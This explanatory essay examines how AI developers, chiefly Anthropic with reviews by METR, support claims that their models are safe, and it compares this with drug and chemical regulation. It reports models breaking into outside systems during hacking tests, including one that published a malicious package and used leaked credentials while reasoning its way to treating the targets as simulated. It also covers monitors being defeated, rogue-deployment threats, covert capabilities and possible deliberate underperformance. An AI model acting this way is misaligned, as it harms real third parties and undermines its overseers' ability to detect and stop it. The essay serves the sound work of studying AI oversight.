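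Developers usually support a rule-out claim with tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails the easier test would almost certainly fail the dangerous task, but a model that passes might fail it too, so a pass doesn't settle whether the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose 95 percent of models with the ability pass a test, compared with 5 percent of models without it. A failure is then 19 times as probable from a model without the ability. If, a few years later, models without the ability have improved so much at other tasks that 94 percent of them pass too, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for both a pass and a failure, and researchers call the test saturated.

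A developer whose model has saturated its tests can build harder ones, or treat the model as having the dangerous capability until someone shows otherwise. It can also ask employees who use the model every day. They notice things a test score leaves out, such as how often the model loses track of a long project. But their employer would prefer that the model lack the capability, and without a settled method for judging this, that preference can easily bias their answer.

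Most of the public evidence about how companies handle this problem comes from Anthropic, because it publishes the most. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders can't find errors in reports that a company doesn't publish, so Anthropic's longer list of known faults doesn't show that it is more careless than the others.

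OpenAI has also had to supplement test results with its own assurances. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, another AI checked the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

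### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up work on weapons, or on more powerful AI, before anyone was ready. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood that field best. Most of its tests of how well models work on their own were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains.

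The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. Eleven people chose the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

Anthropic then sent direct messages to only those five to clarify what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of an updated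 version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even 16 clear answers would have proved little, because the lowest option covered any chance from 0 to 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer. A release board with a 4 percent threshold could not have used the result. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in a percentage.

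The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards stricter than those it was using, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level for AI research. METR didn't think it was wrong to state the purpose, and the words "or in" make the sentence fairly balanced. The label on the table with the key question was less balanced, because it referred to capabilities that a human researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see" in the model within three months.

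METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, the follow-up could have skewed the result. If some of the five had misread the question, some of the 11 may have too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the survey intended, and nobody asked them. As when a company reruns only the tests that raise alarms, the remaining errors would mostly be reassuring. Anthropic could have fixed this by messaging the 11 as well.

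Based on its randomized trials, METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer. The same error would have led Anthropic's employees to overrate the model, which would make the survey less reliable but not falsely reassuring.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. Its own tests persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That evidence arrived after Anthropic had released the model, so it can't justify the company's confidence at the time.

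METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had argued only that the model couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction. Critics of narrow safety cases had warned that a company can answer a narrow question correctly and still miss the danger.

Saturation also makes outside evaluators depend more on the company for information. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days.

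### Whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace

By August the argument had moved from full automation to the speed of progress. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company responds as its models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's work on AI research, rather than more computing power or other resources, caused the increase.

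In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

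In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public wording was accurate as a best guess, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading about how sure the company was. Suppose the private estimate left a 40 percent chance that the true factor was above two. If missing the threshold would be four times as bad as declaring it too early, the company should act once that chance passes 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. An early warning should come before anyone is sure, so a company that waits until its central estimate passes two loses much of the benefit.

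METR also studied Anthropic's pace directly from August to October. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Their main benchmark analysis, which combined scores from many tests into one index, gave a factor of about 1.9. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the main estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

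Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is plausible but not certain, because the policy and METR use different baselines. The policy compares the current pace with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made much difference, while METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. METR's factor of 1.9 might therefore be smaller when measured against the policy's baseline.

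METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That would fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the pace. But on Cotra's account, the policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, which is a low standard of proof for the cause.

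Either side could also cite figures that measure something other than how fast the models improve. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated in July that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on Anthropic merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and stressed that others at METR disagreed.

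Cotra shows how a large increase in personal speed could produce a much smaller increase in overall progress. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She guesses two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. She raises this estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. A critic who quoted the 12-fold figure as the pace of AI progress would therefore exaggerate that pace about sixfold.

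The published estimates rose through the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in an Anthropic system card, about six weeks before METR's study, to about 1.7 in another card and 1.9 in the study. He also says METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If so, their expectations are unlikely to explain the finding.

Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing came months after the August report, so both statements can be true. But investors learned that the threshold was close, which readers of the public risk report could not easily have worked out from "not yet".

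### Precautions against biological weapons

Anthropic had responded differently to uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy then called for stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, on any model that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar choice that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

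Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that the danger was absent, and made stricter safeguards the default. This makes sense if helping someone build a weapon is much worse than refusing a legitimate biologist. It also shows that companies don't always interpret inconclusive tests in their own favor. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists its biological safeguards among safety measures that were commercially costly. He says Anthropic has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons.

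The precaution still allowed Anthropic to sell the model. The filters lost it some customers and used some computing power, while withholding the model would have prevented the launch. The decision therefore shows that the company would accept a moderate loss when it couldn't rule out a danger, but not that it would accept a large one.

### Eleven months without filters

The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker.

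According to The Next Web, a setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without searching the raw transcripts. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, it admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

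Before the disclosure, Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Employees read those 62 and a random 30 of the rest, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

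That conclusion is reasonable, but the check could have missed anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The sample was also small. If the 30 came from the 378 exercise transcripts, finding no misuse in them is still consistent, by the rule of three, with misuse in up to about 10 percent of the 378, or several dozen transcripts.

The gap may be a case of people not checking evidence they welcomed. The platforms would have produced no alerts whether nobody was misusing them or the filters were off. But the deliberate exercises should have set off working filters many times, so the lack of alerts from them was a warning sign. Anyone who had asked why people paid to provoke alerts had produced none could have found the fault within days.

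A more innocent explanation is that nobody complains when filters let everything through. If the filters had blocked every contractor, the contractors would have complained and Anthropic would have fixed the fault quickly. A company can therefore find its false alarms much sooner than its false clearances, even if its employees have no preference between them. No published evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic avoided looking for the fault. To correct the imbalance, a company has to send harmful test requests through every route into its models and check that the filters stop them.

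Anthropic's response was more even-handed. It published a failure that outsiders were unlikely to discover, lowered its assessment of how safe it had been, and wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also disclosed a second incident, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking filters for about two weeks. Statements like these deserve more weight than reassuring ones because the company had a motive not to make them.

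### How the scaling policy changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from early 2026, changed what happens when the company can't show that a risk is low. Nathan Calvin, a critic who campaigns for AI safety, says the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in that situation. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, a fixed promise to stop could give a less careful company the lead.

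Every developer can say the same, as with the earlier argument about careless rivals. If Calvin's description is right, the change weakens the burden of proof, because the company no longer has to stop if its evidence fails to persuade. It still has to produce evidence about its risks, and its risk reports provide this in unusual detail. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complains that the August report several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

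Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new research threshold covers acceleration without full automation, which partly addresses METR's objection to the February report. It also includes a number that outsiders can debate, whereas the earlier question was whether 16 people thought a model could replace a colleague.

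The new weapons threshold is harder to cross than the old one. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. Under the new wording, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for experts who are hard to find. According to the report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was so vague that a good textbook might have met it. But when a company redefines a danger and its models may already meet the old definition, readers may suspect that it chose the new one to suit the models. The report does at least include enough information for readers to apply the old wording themselves and see that the models might have met it.

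## Company reports that a model is not misaligned

A model that could do serious damage may still be safe if it reliably behaves well. Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions or standards of the people responsible for it. A company that says its model is not misaligned is making a rule-out claim about a tendency, which is harder to support than one about an ability.

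Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment more exactly, as a property of a computation that a model performs in a particular context (thezvi quotes the definition in full). The computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the written principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. Nobody has to be able to observe the computation. Putting a security hole in a program on purpose counts as misalignment even if no one ever finds the hole, but doing so by mistake does not.

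The definition covers hidden sabotage, which people fear most, but leaves out accidents. thezvi objects that most of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of what its agents were trying to do.

### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still rated the risk very low for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it rated the risk from Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as low.

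None of these ratings comes with a number, so a release board with a 0.1 percent threshold couldn't tell whether "low" was above or below it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

In August, Anthropic reasoned that the risk covered by its main argument was very low, but rated it low because it had become less certain of that reasoning. This asymmetry is defensible because underrating the risk would be worse than overrating it, and thezvi agreed with the choice. But he noticed that it didn't affect the overall rating, which would have been low anyway because the report separately rated the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned as low.

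### The August argument

The argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment might appear only in rare conditions that no test includes. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent.

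Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models do badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behavior found so far was not catastrophic |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Nobody has seen it in earlier models, in training or in tests |
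| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar reasons, held with less confidence, and the models' limited skill |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need many attempts, and staff would notice at least one |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Little, so the argument relies mostly on Claim 3 |
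| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Staff identified eight ways a catastrophe could come about |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want to |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Claim 1 matters most because Claims 3, 4 and 5 all treat the lack of visible sabotage as a sign that there is none. That inference is sound only if sabotage would have been visible. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

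Suppose 10 percent of models have a severe fault and, independently, 5 percent of models are good at hiding faults. Monitoring would reveal the fault in 95 percent of faulty models that are not good at hiding it, but in only 10 percent of those that are. If staff monitor a model and see no fault, the chance that it has one falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Nearly half of that 1 percent comes from the 5 percent of models that are good at hiding faults.

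Suppose the staff also rely on this monitoring to stop a faulty model when it acts, with the same chances of success. The chance that a model has a fault and nobody stops it is about 0.5 percent, and models that can hide account for about 94 percent of these cases. Someone who treated noticing the fault and stopping the harm as independent safeguards would multiply the 1 percent by monitoring's average failure rate, about 9 percent, and get roughly 0.1 percent. That is about a fifth of the right answer, because both safeguards fail on the same models.

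The evidence for Claim 1 comes mostly from tests. According to thezvi, models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. But a model with strong covert capabilities might also do badly on purpose. Evidence from inside the model helps because it doesn't depend on the model's outputs. The record of weaker models also helps if covert capabilities develop gradually. Anthropic lists as limitations of the argument that capabilities might change suddenly and that models might recognize tests more often, or be better at hiding, than it thinks. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is skeptical of the evidence for it.

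His main objection to Claim 7 is that Anthropic designed its defenses knowing the eight threats on its list, which range from secretly putting little effort into safety research to influencing decisions in major governments. Success against those eight is therefore weaker evidence that the defenses would stop a ninth that nobody thought of, just as a student's marks on questions she has seen beforehand are weak evidence of how well she knows the rest of the subject.

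Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 first gave reasons to expect the model to behave well, then presented the results of the company's alignment tests, and only then claimed that the model couldn't undermine those tests. In August, Anthropic moved this assumption to the front, which made the argument easier to challenge.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these arguments since the pilot and agreed with each overall rating, but its criticism of the reasoning has become more severe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which accepted the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that several supporting claims were weak. METR's agreement with the 2026 rating depended partly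 on weeks of public use without a major incident.

The August report got a more critical review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

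The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions didn't change.

A conclusion can be right even when the case for it fails. Suppose a company argues that its warehouse is safe from fire because the sprinklers work. An inspector finds that nobody has tested the sprinklers, but she agrees that the warehouse is safe because it is almost empty. The company hasn't met its burden of proof, since its evidence doesn't support its claim. It could still reasonably keep the warehouse open for the inspector's reason, but that reason will stop applying as the warehouse fills up.

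METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models become more capable. The August report tried to show that the models would behave well and that safeguards would limit the harm if they didn't, but METR was persuaded mainly by the models' inability to cause the harm. Of the four types of safety argument described earlier, researchers expected inability to be the first that developers could no longer use.

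METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes a pilot study of AI agents working inside the companies that build them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether such agents could start "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarizes the finding as means, motive and opportunity for minimal rogue deployments at all four companies. But the models were so bad at key parts of the process that they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

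As part of the study, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and acted as a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reports that he defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find defeating them very hard, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught his planning if they had been able to read it. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on Claim 1, because if the monitors are weak, much of the protection comes from models having to plan where someone can see.

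### Break-ins during tests

Misconduct that is visible in a model's records can also go unnoticed if nobody checks them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its own models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

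On July 30 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, says the company later walked this back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

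The misconfiguration explains how the models reached outside systems, but not what they did there. Anthropic's explanation for their behavior was, in effect, that they thought they were in a simulation. Its evidence was that the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. Anthropic blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. That is plausible, and the speed was to its credit. But the first explanation was also more comfortable for the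 company, which published it before checking it thoroughly.

Another test is evidence that misconfiguration doesn't explain everything. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on August 4, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it released its risk report ten days later.

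Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and nobody noticed until August. Anthropic says the models did not try to hide what they had done in any of the four incidents. So even if Claim 1 is true, a lack of reported misconduct proves little unless the company searches well. thezvi raised the same objection to the August report, asking how Anthropic could be sure it would notice sabotage when it had overlooked the open connections.

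The company then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the method. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

People outside Anthropic also disagreed about what such incidents meant. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis, while security professionals mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. They think the incidents are primarily a security problem and that spending on controlling models will probably do more good than spending on aligning them. But they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

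These explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents in its own tests, so isolation is the obvious thing to fix. Conclusions about the models from these incidents are a separate matter and depend on how a well-aligned model would have behaved with the same open connection.

### How a model explained away the evidence

The most serious of the four incidents involved Mythos 5. To solve its exercise, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new software. The model used one company's leaked credentials to get into that company's live database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", but it later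 concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

To test that conclusion, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the record. The copies rated 79 percent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence as real in about 1 percent of cases.

The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the figure for the incident counts remarks the model made unprompted. The original model had also read an instruction saying it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real connection. As in the saliva-strip experiment, prior belief could explain some of the apparent bias.

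The model's belief that it was in a simulation can't easily explain all of its behavior. If it started out 99 percent sure of this, and each new observation was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, then after ten independent observations it should have been about 91 percent sure that the internet was real. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A perfect simulation would produce all the same observations, but few people would build a copy of the whole internet for a hacking exercise.

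How the model's answers changed is also hard to explain by prior belief. Anthropic reran the incident from many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The rate later fell to nearly zero, even though signs that the internet was real kept accumulating.

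In other reruns, researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. When the model admitted a possible risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time. Telling it that its operators wouldn't read the answer raised the rate at which it acknowledged possible harm from 13 to 27 percent. That instruction had no bearing on whether the internet was real, so an answer based only on the evidence shouldn't have changed.

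The model did respond to a message stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route after that, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This resembles Gilovich's "Must I believe this?" because the model gave up the convenient conclusion only when the evidence was conclusive.

People disagree about whether a model can wish for anything, but its reasoning can still favor whatever lets it finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, which fits Kunda's account of people who feel objective while reasoning toward a conclusion they want. A simpler cause, which Anthropic calls momentum, may also have contributed. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when given immediately before the next action,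 but only 40 percent of the time when given three turns earlier.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, but stopped its attack once it realized the mistake. In most reruns it carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but recklessly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

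Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, though biased reasoning has generally decreased in its newer models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious, which weakens the part of Claim 3 that relies on such tests, even though the incidents were far from catastrophic.

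### Using a model to review the report

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment argument. A model can read a long report quickly and compare passages that a tired person might not connect. But Anthropic asked one of its own models to assess a safety case about them, shortly before it discovered how badly one of them could misread evidence.

A persuasive argument may mislead the reviewer. Anthropic tried some new monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A risk report is also a long argument for a reassuring conclusion. Mythos 5 judged evidence better when it saw each piece without the surrounding story, so a model might review a report better if it saw the raw evidence before the company's interpretation.

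The reviewer could also be misaligned. If a misaligned model would approve the report as often as an aligned one, its approval is not evidence that the models are aligned. Specific criticism is more useful, because people can check it without trusting the reviewer. Claude's review included some. According to thezvi, it raised a concern he also had, that a company that knows what its alignment tests measure may end up training its models to do well on them, and it cited the sections of the report where readers could look for signs of this.

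## How laws divide the burden between companies and regulators

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as low and decided that this was low enough to keep selling them. No American law required it to persuade a regulator first. A law that did so would also have to set the standard of proof and what happens if that standard isn't met. Governments made these choices long ago for drugs, chemicals and workplaces, with very different results.

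| Law | Who must prove what | Standard | If nobody proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, since 1962 | The company must prove that the drug is safe and works | "Substantial evidence" of benefit, from well-controlled studies | The drug stays off the market |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | The regulator must prove an unreasonable risk | Substantial evidence, and no milder remedy would do | The chemical stays on sale |
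| EU chemicals, since 2007 | The company must supply safety data | More data for larger quantities | The company can't sell the chemical |
| British workplaces, since 1974 | Once the prosecutor shows a risk, the employer must prove it did all that was reasonably practicable | More likely than not | The court convicts the employer |

### Drug approval and its delays

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug for infections in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could start selling after 60 days unless the regulator, the FDA, objected, so the default favored the company. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60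 days each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to thousands of severe birth defects.

In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. A reviewer can no longer let a drug through by doing nothing. Companies also have to show that their drugs work.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law did more harm than good, because patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that new drugs had become scarcer abroad too. Britain did get several heart drugs years before the United States. One of them, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from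 general use in the mid-1970s.

Some of the delay had little to do with the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Over the next decade the typical review time fell by about half, although companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

The standard of proof may still be wrong for particular diseases. The FDA typically requires a trial result so good that a useless drug would produce it no more than 2.5 percent of the time. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated the limit that would do the least harm, counting both patients who take bad drugs and those who miss good ones. Their estimate was 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most people who have it, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. Similarly, a single release threshold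 for every AI model would probably be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Regulators can also approve a product early and ask for better evidence later, but the approval may be hard to reverse. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on the condition that the company run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The company contested the FDA's attempt to remove the drug, which stayed on the market until 2023. An AI developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them.

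### Two ways to regulate chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without new tests. To make a company test one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. By the late 2000s, the agency had required tests of only about 200. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it didn't have to run safety tests and could go ahead if the agency did nothing.

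The EPA spent ten years on asbestos and reviewed more than 100 studies before it banned most asbestos products in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they held that the EPA hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. They also thought some of the bans cost too much. The agency's own estimate for the ban on asbestos pipe was $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. Finally, they faulted the agency for not adequately examining the dangers of asbestos substitutes.

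That last criticism is fair, and it resembles Steel's demand that a precaution pass the same test as the danger. The "least burdensome" rule did more damage, because the EPA had to rule out every milder remedy before it could act. The EPA didn't ban another existing chemical under this power for the next 25 years. Congress removed the rule in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos that companies still imported.

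The European Union put the burden on companies in a law known as REACH, which took effect in 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical per year has to register it and supply information about its hazards. Under an article titled "No data, no market", a company that doesn't do this can't legally sell the chemical, whereas under the American act a lack of data made a company hard to regulate. The registration requirement covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and companies have registered more than 20,000.

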